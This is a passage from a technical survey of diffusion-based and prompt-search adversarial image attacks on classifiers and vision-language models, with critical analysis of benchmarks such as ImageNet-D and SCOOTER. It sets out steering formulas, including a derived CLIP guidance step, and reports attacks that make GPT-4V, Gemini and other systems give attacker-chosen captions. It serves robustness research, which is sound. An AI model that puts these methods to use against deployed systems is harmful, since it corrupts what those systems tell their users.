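AdvDiff needs no photograph. Dai and colleagues generate a picture of one class, such as a mushroom, and steer it so that the classifier reports another. They justify the steering with Bayes' theorem. An ordinary denoising step draws the next picture $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The attacker wants to draw only pictures that the classifier $f$ labels as the target class $y_a$, and so multiplies the bell curve by $p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$. Close to $\mu$, the logarithm of that probability is nearly a straight line with slope $g = \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid \mu)$. Completing the square gives

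$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + (x_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot g\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big).$$

The result is the same bell curve, shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. The attacker can therefore take the ordinary step and then add the shift:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \lambda\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The formula gives no shift for DDIM, which adds no fresh noise and so has $\sigma_t = 0$. For that sampler, Dai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the gradient from the network's noise estimate instead.

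The method also steers generation between attempts. Once a picture is finished, it adds a multiple of the classifier's gradient on that picture to the starting noise and generates again, up to five times for ImageNet.

The classifier doesn't work on a picture that is still mostly noise, so on ImageNet the steering acts only during the last fifth of the denoising. By then the layout is largely settled, and the changes still possible are mostly to details. This may be why the perturbations that Dai and colleagues show for a mushroom follow its outline.

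Their derivation supports a narrower claim than they make. It shows that the sampler draws pictures that are likely under the generator's distribution for the class "mushroom" but that the classifier labels as something else. Because the derivation relies on the generator to define a mushroom, the steering favours any pictures in which the generator has drawn a different object.

Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look at 50 generated handwritten digits from each of two attacks and mark those that showed the wrong digit. They marked the digit as wrong in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the older attack by Song and colleagues, which uses a different kind of generator. A failure rate of about 10% is high for digits, and there is no equivalent figure for ImageNet.

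ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8% of the ImageNet pictures AdvDiff generated, but only 17.8% also fooled ViT-B. Another version steers away from the true class instead of towards a chosen one. 36.0% of its pictures fooled ViT-B, but they were less realistic. Their FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, was 22.8, compared with 16.2 for the targeted version and 12.3 for the generator without an attack.

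### Momentum and a switch

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, argue that AdvDiff's steering is too hard to control and often spoils the picture. VENOM runs on Stable Diffusion, so the attacker describes the picture in a prompt, which can be as short as a class name. It can also start from a photograph that the attacker has inverted. It replaces the gradient at each step with a running average:

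$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\,\nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}), \qquad z^*_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + \lambda\, v_t .$$

The step number counts down during generation, so $v_{t+1}$ is the average from the previous step. Here $x_{t-1}$ is the decoded picture and $z_{t-1}$ is the latent. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the picture, which has a different size from the latent, so the program must also backpropagate it through the decoder.

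VENOM switches the steering off as soon as the classifier gives the decoded picture the target label. When the attacker names no target, VENOM chooses the class that the classifier ranks highest after the correct one. If later denoising removes the target label, the steering comes back on, and after two failed attempts it stays on throughout. Switching the steering off early limits the damage to the picture, but it also leaves many pictures just past the point where the label flips. These pictures may not fool a second model or keep the wrong label after resizing.

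VENOM's setup also shows how often a classifier's label differs from the class a generator was asked to draw, even without an attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes from their names, and ResNet-50 recognised only 40% of the pictures. Some names are ambiguous, such as "drake", which is a male duck but also a common surname. The researchers dropped every class that ResNet-50 got wrong in a trial picture, which left 466. ResNet-50 then labelled 72% of new pictures correctly.

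Of the unattacked pictures, 28% already had a wrong label, so an attack that does nothing would score 28% if any wrong label counts as a success. VENOM's success rate of nearly 100% on the model it attacks is well above that, but its figures for defended models and for transfer should be compared with this baseline. AdvDiff's generator learned ImageNet's classes directly and probably agrees with ResNet-50 more often, but Dai and colleagues do not report how often.

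### Putting CLIP in the classifier's place

Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues used the same ten ImageNet classifiers, and Dai and colleagues used classifiers of digits and ImageNet photographs. None of the three attacked CLIP. VENOM's tests use ImageNet classes, with CLIP as one of the measures of picture quality. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Xu and colleagues on pre-trained vision-language models, which they describe as using ACA's constant and a similar loss.

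The methods themselves would work with CLIP in principle. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result. AdvDiff needs only the logarithm of the target label's probability and its gradient, and CLIP supplies both through its softmax over captions. Write $u(x)$ for the image embedding and $v_k$ for the embedding of caption $k$, both scaled to length 1, so that their product is the cosine. With the logit scale $s$,

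$$\log p_a(x) = s\,u(x)\cdot v_a - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(s\,u(x)\cdot v_k\big),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p_a(x) = s\, J(x)^{\top}\Big(v_a - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\, v_k\Big),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the image embedding with respect to the picture. The guided step becomes

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \lambda\,\sigma_t^2\, s\, J(x_{t-1})^{\top}\Big(v_a - \sum_{k} p_k(x_{t-1})\, v_k\Big).$$

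The bracket points from the average of all the captions, weighted by how likely CLIP currently finds them, to the caption that the attacker wants. Suppose there are only two captions, teapot and vase, and the attacker wants vase. If CLIP gives the picture a 95% probability of being a teapot and 5% of being a vase, the bracket is 0.95 times the difference between the vase caption and the teapot caption. Once the vase reaches 99%, the bracket shrinks to 0.01 times that difference. The steering therefore fades on its own, like VENOM's switch but gradually.

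The logit scale has a large effect on the steering. In the teapot example, with cosines of 0.28 and 0.25, the factor in front of the difference is about 95 at a scale of 100. If the attacker leaves out the scale, CLIP's probabilities become 51% and 49% and the factor drops to 0.51, which is nearly 190 times smaller. The steering also stops fading, because the probabilities barely move. A steering strength that suits ResNet-50 therefore can't be reused for CLIP without adjustment.

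CLIP would have the same trouble with noisy images as any other classifier, so an attacker could steer only in the last steps, as AdvDiff does, or decode the estimate of the clean latent $\hat z_0$ at each step and pass the resulting image to CLIP. ACA and SCA are easier to adapt, because the attacker only has to replace the classifier's cross-entropy with $-\log p_y(x')$ over the captions.

An attacker with CLIP's weights would probably succeed on most pictures, because optimised colour curves alone cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 2.2%. The derivation doesn't predict how natural the pictures would look, or how many would still show a teapot. Keeping the teapot recognisable may be harder with CLIP, because the attacker can choose any phrase as a target. For example, steering a teapot towards "A photo of a vase." could well produce something that looks a little like a vase.

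### Four CLIP encoders as the guide

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, did put CLIP inside the sampler, but for a different purpose. Their attack, AdvDiffVLM, is designed to make systems that describe pictures give a description chosen by the attacker. The attacker writes a target caption and uses Stable Diffusion to generate a picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ from it. AdvDiffVLM then adds noise to an unrelated photograph for a fifth of the diffusion process and denoises it while steering it towards the embedding of $x_{\text{tar}}$.

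The steering uses no captions and no softmax. It uses the image encoders of four CLIP models, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and raises the cosine between the two pictures' embeddings:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \cos\big(\phi_i(x_t),\, \phi_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

The score is the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more plausible, and the sampler moves the picture along it. In their paper, Guo and colleagues put a minus sign before the second term, which would push the picture away from the target. They get this sign by differentiating with respect to the current picture $x_t$, although the sampler computes the next one. Since the attack works, their code presumably uses the plus sign above.

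The weights $w_i$ keep one encoder from dominating. An encoder whose cosine has just risen faster than the others' gets a lower weight in the next step:

$$w_i(t) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \exp\big(\tau\, c_j(t+1)/c_j(t+2)\big)}{4\,\exp\big(\tau\, c_i(t+1)/c_i(t+2)\big)},$$

where $c_i(t)$ is encoder $i$'s cosine at step $t$. At their setting of $\tau = 2$, an encoder whose cosine has grown by 5% while the others stood still gets a weight of 0.93 and the others get 1.03, so the correction is mild.

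The steering tends to concentrate visible traces of the target in one part of the picture. To spread them out, AdvDiffVLM restores a small patch of the original photograph at each step, more often choosing areas that matter to the photograph's own label. It then repeats the process ten times, each time starting from the previous result.

Guo and colleagues judged success by the victim systems' descriptions, not by CLIP's zero-shot label. An attack succeeds if the description mentions the main object of the target caption. They also report the cosine similarity between the description and the target caption, computed with CLIP's ViT-B/32 text encoder. The table gives success rates for photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set and 1,000 target captions from COCO. SIA-CWA, with a budget of 16/255, is the strongest of the pixel attacks they compared.

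| Victim | SIA-CWA | AdvDiffVLM | AdvDiffVLM after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 100% | 100% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.5% | 91.2% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 51.8% | 66.7% | 10.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.8% | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| Img2LLM | 40.6% | 43.8% | 10.5% |

UniDiffuser is an easy case because it contains ViT-B/32, one of the four guiding encoders. LLaVA-1.5 is the most informative case for CLIP because the attack transferred to it even though its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, was not among the four. Steering with all four encoders raised the similarity between LLaVA's answers and the target captions by 0.20, compared with 0.06 for ViT-B/32 alone.

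The diffusion model added little on LLaVA, where a pixel attack did almost as well, but it helped more on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. On four commercial systems of the time, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 37 of 100 pictures for GPT-4V (35 for the pixel attack), 17 for Gemini (12), 26 for Copilot (25) and 58 for ERNIE Bot (50). These differences could easily be chance. The clearer gain is in speed, at 139 seconds per picture instead of 732.

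The last column of the table casts doubt on the claim that AdvDiffVLM adds natural content instead of noise. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, which should erase fine patterns and leave visible objects intact. It removed about four fifths of AdvDiffVLM's successes on every victim model and nearly all of the pixel attack's. AdvDiffVLM's changes therefore hold up better, but most of them still seem to depend on fine detail. Its images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.29 from the originals, close to that of the pixel attacks.

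The remaining successes have a different problem. The attack pulls a photograph towards a target picture, say of a skateboarder, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that without the patches its output showed obvious features of the target. If a faint skateboarder is visible in the final picture, a system that mentions one has described the picture correctly. They checked quality with automatic measures, which can't distinguish such a correct description from an error.

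## Generating images from text prompts that CLIP misreads

ACA, AdvDiff and VENOM all need access to the generator's network. Someone who can only type prompts into a commercial image generator can still attack a classifier by looking for prompts that produce images the classifier gets wrong. Two sets of such images matter for CLIP. One comes from a search over the words of the prompt, and the other from generating images for every combination in a long list and keeping those that several models mislabelled.

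### Searching over words

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, attacked animal classifiers through Midjourney, a commercial generator whose weights aren't public. Their prompts fill in the template "NUMBER COLOUR ANIMAL APPEARANCE is GESTURE on the BACKGROUND on a WEATHER day", then ask for the animal to face forward and take up most of the scene, seen from a chosen angle. The animal stays fixed, and each of the other seven blanks, including the angle, has its own word list. The weather, for example, can be sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy or humid. Every attack prompt is therefore readable, whereas *SD-NAE* adjusts the embedding of the class word inside Stable Diffusion.

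A genetic algorithm, the method behind the triangle and wrinkle attacks, chooses the words. It scores a prompt $p$ for animal $y$ by

$$F(p) = \text{ASR}(p) + \lambda\,\cos\big(\phi(G(p)), \psi(t_y)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

where $G(p)$ is the generated picture, $\text{ASR}(p)$ is the share of the prompt's pictures that the victim classifier mislabels, and $t_y$ is a caption such as "a photo of a cat". The second term is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the true caption. Zhu and colleagues added it to keep the animal in the picture.

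The search starts with 20 random prompts per animal. In each round it picks pairs of parents with probability proportional to their scores, and builds each child by taking every word at random from one parent or the other. Each word then has a 1% chance of changing to another from the same list. The algorithm draws the next generation from the children, again in proportion to their scores, and stops after eight generations or once the success rate is high enough. After each generation it deletes two random words of the lowest-scoring prompt from the word lists. These deletions cut the number of queries needed for a 70% success rate from 201 to 127.

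That saving is larger than the description suggests. Twenty seven-word prompts contain 140 words, so a 1% mutation rate changes one or two words per generation. Nearly all the progress must come from recombining the words of the first 20 prompts, and deleting words from a list that the search rarely uses should make little difference. The program may also remove the deleted words from the surviving prompts.

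The CLIP term is puzzling in a similar way, because its weight is so small. Raising a picture's cosine similarity with the true caption from 0.25 to 0.30 adds 0.005 to the score. If each prompt produces eight pictures, one more misclassified picture adds 0.125, which is 25 times as much. Yet when ten volunteers rated how strongly the pictures showed the intended animal, on a scale from 1 to 10, 50 pictures from a search with the term averaged 8.1 and 50 from a search without it averaged 3.3. Either the program scales the similarity differently from the formula, or something else caused the difference between the two searches.

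The rating of 3.3 suggests that when the search omits the term, many of its successes are the false ones Dai and colleagues warned about, in which the generator fails to draw the requested class.

### How much the search adds

Zhu and colleagues used two versions of ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. One was trained on ImageNet, and the other was trained further on Animals-10, a set of photographs of ten animals. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that each version mislabelled for dogs, for chickens, and on average across all ten animals.

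| Prompts | ImageNet: average | Dog | Chicken | Animals-10: average | Dog | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("generate an image of dog") | 4.1 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Random words in the template | 36.5 | 76.5 | 3.0 | 29.3 | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Searched words | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 76.6 | 95.9 |

Filling the template with random words raises the failure rate from 4.1% to 36.5%, and the search adds another 48 percentage points. Combinatorial testing, a standard way to cover many word combinations with few prompts, does no better than random words.

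The dog and chicken columns help to show whether the random-word pictures contain the right animal. The ImageNet version labelled 97% of the random-word chickens as chickens, so most of them must look like chickens, but the Animals-10 version got nearly half wrong. With dogs it was the other way round. Unless the two sets of random-word pictures were very different, most of these errors come from the classifier rather than Midjourney. This argument doesn't cover the searched pictures, because both versions fail on most of them.

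Part of the search's gain could also be luck. A prompt with a true failure rate of 50% will produce at least seven failures in eight pictures about 3.5% of the time, so among 160 such prompts (20 in each of eight generations), five or six would look like strong attacks. Retesting the selected prompts on new pictures removes this effect, and Zhu and colleagues report that their prompts remained effective when they repeated the queries.

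Zhu and colleagues also looked for the words responsible. Among 198 misclassified pictures from the most successful prompts, 61% had "green" in the colour slot, 53% had "stretching" as the gesture, 51% had "two" as the number and 46% had "foggy" weather. These frequencies are weak evidence, since a harmless word can spread through a genetic algorithm by sharing a prompt with a harmful one. They therefore put the frequent words into 12 new prompts, such as a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day, and ResNet-101 mislabelled 73% of the 48 pictures. The weakness also appeared in photographs found through Google. The model mislabelled 42% of 50 photographs found with phrases like "A cat is stretching", compared with 14% of 50 found with phrases containing random words.

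Images made to fool one classifier usually fooled the others too. Images made against ResNet fooled 11 other classifiers 86 to 92% of the time. Images made against ConvNeXt-L, an adversarially trained network, fooled nine of 11 other classifiers more often than they fooled ConvNeXt-L itself. Attacks that exploit one network's quirks transfer poorly, as tAdv's copied textures did, so these images must be difficult in some way that many networks share. They may show real animals in unusual conditions, or they may not show the animal clearly, and transfer rates alone are not enough to tell which.

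### The same attack as a test of CLIP

Zhu and colleagues used CLIP to evaluate the pictures but did not attack it. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, repeated the procedure with Z-Image, an open-source generator, and used the pictures to test CLIP and other vision-language models. They kept the 20 starting prompts, the eight generations and the CLIP term, and produced prompts like "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The test set has 100 pictures for each of ten animals.

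CLIP almost certainly labelled 38.25% of the pictures correctly and about 62% wrongly. Jia and colleagues give the figure in a sentence about a drop in performance, but they report classification as top-1 accuracy, and the other percentages in the passage are accuracies. The figure is probably an average over several models, because one model's accuracy on 1,000 pictures has to be a multiple of 0.1%. It is consistent with an average over the study's four ordinary CLIP models, three from OpenAI and one with a ResNet image encoder. Such an average could hide large differences between the models.

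The search also needs a classifier to attack, and Jia and colleagues don't name theirs. They report that the final prompts fooled it more than 84% of the time. CLIP's error rate is much lower, so they probably attacked another network, perhaps ResNet-101 again. If so, CLIP's 38.25% accuracy shows how well the attack transfers, and a search aimed directly at CLIP would probably lower that accuracy further.

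No control measures how often CLIP mislabels plain Z-Image pictures of the same animals, or pictures generated from random words. ResNet-101 mislabelled about a third of Midjourney's random-word pictures, so a large part of CLIP's 62% error rate could come from strange prompts rather than from the search. The controls would cost little, since Z-Image is free to run.

Jia and colleagues explain the result as a weakness in how CLIP handles subtle changes in language. This can't be right for the classification test, because CLIP never reads the prompts and its captions stay fixed, so whatever misleads it must be in the picture. They write once, in describing the test set, that the pictures contain "misleading textual elements". If that meant written words, part of the drop could come from CLIP's known tendency to read labels in a picture and ignore the object. The phrase probably refers loosely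 to the prompts, because they test written labels separately.

### CLIP as both judge and subject

The CLIP term makes the test circular. The search favours pictures whose CLIP embedding is close to that of "a photo of a dog", and the zero-shot test then counts a picture as correct if that same caption is the closest one. If the term had any effect, it favoured pictures that CLIP classifies correctly, so CLIP's accuracy would be higher than on a set selected without CLIP.

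The bias is limited because the term rewards closeness to the true caption without accounting for closeness to competing captions. Suppose a picture of two green dogs in a foggy field has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.28 with "a photo of a sheep". This picture gets a better score than one with similarities of 0.24 and 0.20 to the same captions, although CLIP mislabels the first picture and labels the second correctly.

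The circularity harms the labels more than the score. A low CLIP similarity can mean that Z-Image's picture contains no dog, or that it contains a dog that CLIP fails to recognise. The similarity term penalises both kinds of picture alike, although removing the first makes the test fairer and removing the second hides CLIP's worst mistakes. Jia and colleagues describe no human check of the generated pictures, so nobody knows how many of the remaining errors are CLIP's. Having people label the 1,000 pictures would settle this, and using a similarity score from a model outside the CLIP family would remove the circularity.

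Comparisons between models are more reliable, since every model is tested on the same images, including the faulty ones. Jia and colleagues report that SigLIP 2, a similar model with a different training loss, was more robust than CLIP in nearly all their tests. The 22 models also include adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

### Ordinary objects in unusual settings

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *ImageNet-D* without searching over words. They paired each of 113 object categories, such as backpack, bench and ladle, with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, changing only one attribute at a time, for a total of 61,811 combinations. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images for every combination, from prompts like "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".

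CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly labelled 95.8% of the generated background pictures, 94.0% of the texture pictures and 93.8% of the material pictures, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet's photographs. Generated pictures tend to show one large object in plain view, which may explain why they were easier to label than ImageNet's photographs.

To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only "shared failures", the images that all four of their surrogate models mislabelled. The surrogates stood in for the future models that the test should challenge. Three were CLIP models, with ViT-L/14, ViT-L/14 at a higher input resolution, and ResNet-50 as image encoders, and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. Using more surrogates lowered the accuracy of other models, though the decline slowed after four.

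Graduate students then checked the pictures, followed by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each picture, the workers saw the name of the intended object and answered whether they could recognise that object and whether the thing shown could serve as one. A picture counted as valid if the answer to either question was yes. Each batch of up to 20 pictures contained one that clearly showed the object, one that clearly didn't and two repeats, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who got these wrong. The 679 workers who passed reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of the pictures.

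The final set contains 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. CLIP often mistakes an object for something related to its setting. ViT-L/14 labelled a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks, and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to such a picture, it often returned photographs with a similar background, or of an object that usually appears in that setting.

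### How the filter sets the score

ImageNet-D cannot measure the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14. This model was one of the surrogates used to select the images, and the set contains only images that it misclassified, so it would always score 0%. Zhang and colleagues therefore report no ImageNet-D score for it. The 46.05-point drop in CLIP's accuracy that they report is for the smaller ViT-B/16, which fell from 67.95% to 21.90%.

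For a model outside the surrogates, the score on a filtered set is a conditional probability:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{new model right} \mid \text{all surrogates wrong}).$$

A new model's accuracy on the filtered set depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the surrogates, and hardly at all on its overall error rate. For example, if all four surrogates fail on 300 pictures in a pool of 10,000, those 300 form the filtered set. A new model that mislabels 600 pictures in the pool, including 234 of those 300, has 94% accuracy on the pool and 22% on the filtered set.

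In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 111,098 generated images that the surrogate models had labelled correctly. If these came from the same pool as ImageNet-D, then ImageNet-D makes up at most 4.2% of that pool, and the ImageNet-D images that ViT-B/16 gets wrong make up at most 3.3%. ViT-B/16's accuracy on the whole pool could therefore be as high as about 97%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

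They also applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested three other models on the photographs that remained. This experiment best separates the effect of the filter from that of the generated pictures. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the zeros for ViT-L/14 follow from the filter.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs that fooled all surrogates | ImageNet-D |
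|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (surrogate) | 74.6 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

Ordinary photographs, filtered in the same way, were harder than ImageNet-D for every model. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that generated pictures can expose shared weaknesses as well as real photographs do. The result also implies that low accuracy on ImageNet-D is not evidence that unusual backgrounds and textures are especially difficult, since a filter like this would produce low scores on almost any collection. The comparison is inexact because nobody rechecked the labels of the filtered photographs, and some of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

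Wrong labels matter much more after filtering than before. If Stable Diffusion drew the wrong object in 1% of the pictures, and CLIP disagreed with the intended label on 5% of them, the misdrawn pictures would make up a fifth of CLIP's failures. The human check is meant to remove such pictures, and it seems to have worked reasonably well. Even if every disagreement among the workers meant a wrong label, about 91% of the pictures would still be valid, so wrong labels cannot explain an accuracy of 22%.

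The filter also selects for quirks of individual networks. The ResNet-50 used as a surrogate must have scored zero on ImageNet-D, but an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline elsewhere scored 10.2%. The two presumably had different weights, in which case retraining the same kind of network was enough to get a tenth of the images right.

### Comparing models on a filtered set

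A filtered test is harder for models the more closely they resemble the surrogates. Three of ImageNet-D's four surrogates are CLIP models, so the test is biased against CLIP. Even so, the three CLIP models not used as surrogates scored about 22%, compared with 7 to 14% for 17 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. CLIP's advantage on unusual objects is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores.

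The filter probably also favours newer models that work differently from the surrogates. In the tutorial *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, published by the software company Voxel51, Sahota (2025) reports that the image encoder AIMv2 did better than CLIP. If the CLIP model in that comparison was one of the surrogates, any model that does better than chance would beat it. Testing both encoders on the unfiltered pool would be fairer.

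*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* uses ImageNet-D to compare CLIP with LLaVA, but their scores are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 a choice between two answers, the true category and the wrong category that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance and its 36.3% on materials is clearly worse, while CLIP ViT-B/16's 21.9% comes from a much longer list of labels. LLaVA also uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, so it was tested on pictures that its own encoder tends to misread, with that encoder's top-rated wrong category as the alternative. LLaVA-1.5 reached 72.0% under the same conditions, and two versions of the later LLaVA-NeXT reached 72.9% and 64.8%.

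Training on generated pictures can matter more than a model's size or design. Zhang and colleagues gave ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, further training that included the 111,098 easy pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, higher than that of any of the three CLIP models tested. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of household objects in unusual positions, its accuracy rose by less than five points, to 26.1%. Most of the gain on ImageNet-D therefore seems specific to Stable Diffusion's pictures or to the objects and settings in the prompts.

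Selecting images because models misclassify them predates diffusion models. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, used this method, called adversarial filtration, to build ImageNet-A from real photographs. According to Jia and colleagues, ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 models mislabelled, each with less than 15% confidence in the true class, while people label about 90% of them correctly. The filter did not use CLIP, so ImageNet-A does not lower CLIP's accuracy by selecting for its mistakes, whereas ImageNet-D does. The ranking of CLIP and ResNet-50 on either set therefore mostly reflects which model was used for filtering.

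## Whether people still see the right object and a natural picture

People can reject an attacked picture for two reasons. They may no longer see the original object, as when a generator redraws a teapot as a vase, which makes the label wrong even if the photograph looks flawless. Or they may still see the object but notice that the picture has been altered, as with a frog turned blue. Researchers therefore need to ask people both what a picture shows and whether it looks unaltered.

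*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an attack on pictures from StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator. Three crowd workers chose a label for each of 4,800 attacked pictures, and their majority vote matched the intended class 99.2% of the time. In a separate test, workers judged whether pictures were real or generated. They took 74.7% of the unattacked generated pictures for real, compared with 74.3% and 70.8% for two versions of the attack. The attack made pictures only slightly less likely to pass as real, but the baseline was generated pictures, about a quarter of which workers already recognized as fake.

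### Correcting the success rate for lost labels

People find the object in an altered photograph more easily if they have already seen the original, so the test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) shows the altered picture first. Participants pick one of ten labels and mark their confidence as low or higher, then do the same for the original. Their answers for the originals measure how often people choose the wrong label without any attack.

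The number of judges and the voting rule also affect how many labels count as correct. Song and colleagues counted a label as correct if most of five workers chose it, but all five agreed on only about half of the pictures, with some variation between datasets. If each worker independently had an 80% chance of accepting a picture's label, a majority of five would accept it 94% of the time, but all five would accept it only 33% of the time.

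*Defuse* (2021), which uses generated digits to find a classifier's weaknesses, reports that people agreed slightly less about pictures from regions where the classifier fails. Some pictures that fool a model are ambiguous. Invalid pictures may therefore be more common among an attack's successes than among its failures, so people should check the successes specifically.

For example, an attacker alters 100 photographs that CLIP labelled correctly, and CLIP mislabels 80 of the results. People look at those 80 and reject the original label on 30. The valid success rate is

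$$\frac{80 - 30}{100} = 50\%.$$

One could also remove the invalid pictures from the total. If people accept the label on all 20 pictures that CLIP still gets right, 70 pictures keep their label and CLIP mislabels 50 of them, which is 71%. This is CLIP's error rate on pictures that still show the object. An attack that ruins most of its pictures can still have a high error rate by this measure, so reports of it should include the number of discarded pictures. The 50% is the better measure of the attack because it is the chance that an attempt produces a valid adversarial picture.

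Liu and colleagues relit photographs and Hu and colleagues added wrinkles to photographs, but neither group asked people for labels. The most effective wrinkles lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP by 51 points. If people rejected the label on the same share of those failures as in the example, about 32 points of that drop would remain.

### SCOOTER

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions. People give the altered picture $x'$ the same label as the original $x$, the model gives it a different one, and

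$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta,$$

where $R$ is a person's rating of how real a picture looks and $\Delta$ is a tolerance. The last condition is stricter than the rules of the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, which required an unambiguous object but did not require the attacker to hide the alteration. SCOOTER tests only this condition with people.

Fazlija and colleagues ran six studies, one per attack, on Prolific, a marketplace for paid online studies. They invited 599 people and kept complete answers from 346, whom they paid at a rate of £9 an hour for a session of about 18 minutes. In four of the studies, the total number of people who passed, failed or dropped out exceeds the number invited by up to 22, and the paper doesn't explain why. The participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were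 overrepresented.

Prolific first filtered out anyone who reported being colour-blind or not fluent in English. Participants then had to read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake. Next, they saw six pairs of pictures, each with an unmodified photograph and one that the researchers had changed in a photo editor, and had to identify the changed one in at least five pairs. The main task included six attention checks, three with badly corrupted pictures and three with written instructions on the pictures. Failing two disqualified a participant.

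In the main task, each person rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked pictures, shown one at a time in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The photographs came from a set of 2,966 that the victim classifier had labelled correctly, each with a single ImageNet object and no visible editing. The attacked pictures came from successful attacks on the same set, but a participant did not necessarily see both versions of a picture.

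Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, the two one-sided tests procedure, to check whether attacked pictures look as real as photographs. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because failing to find a difference may only mean that there were too few raters. If $d$ is the average rating of photographs minus that of attacked pictures, the two are considered equivalent only when the test rejects both $d < -0.2$ and $d > 0.2$. Before the test, a statistical model accounts for each person having rated a different random selection of pictures.

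The limit of 0.2 comes from drawing 50 million random groups of 50 raters and measuring how much their average rating of photographs varied. It reflects chance variation between groups, not the smallest difference a viewer would notice. The choice of limit didn't affect the outcome, because the differences were at least five times as large.

Three of the attacks change colours. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack applies a single hue and saturation shift, cAdv uses a colouring network, and NCF recolours regions using realistic colour distributions. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack alters a photograph's latent, AdvPP samples pictures close to the original, and ACA alters the noise from which the photograph is regenerated. The success rate in the table is the share of the 2,966 photographs that fooled the victim model after the attack.

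| Attack | Success rate | Rating of attacked pictures | Rating of photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Fazlija and colleagues don't report how often people caught an attacked picture, but their average ratings imply a minimum. The lowest possible rating is −2, and any rating not on the "modified" side is at least 0, so an average of −1.69 means at least 84% of the ratings were on the "modified" side. The minimum is also 84% for cAdv, 69% for DiffAttack, 58% for ACA, 53% for the hue shift and 26% for AdvPP.

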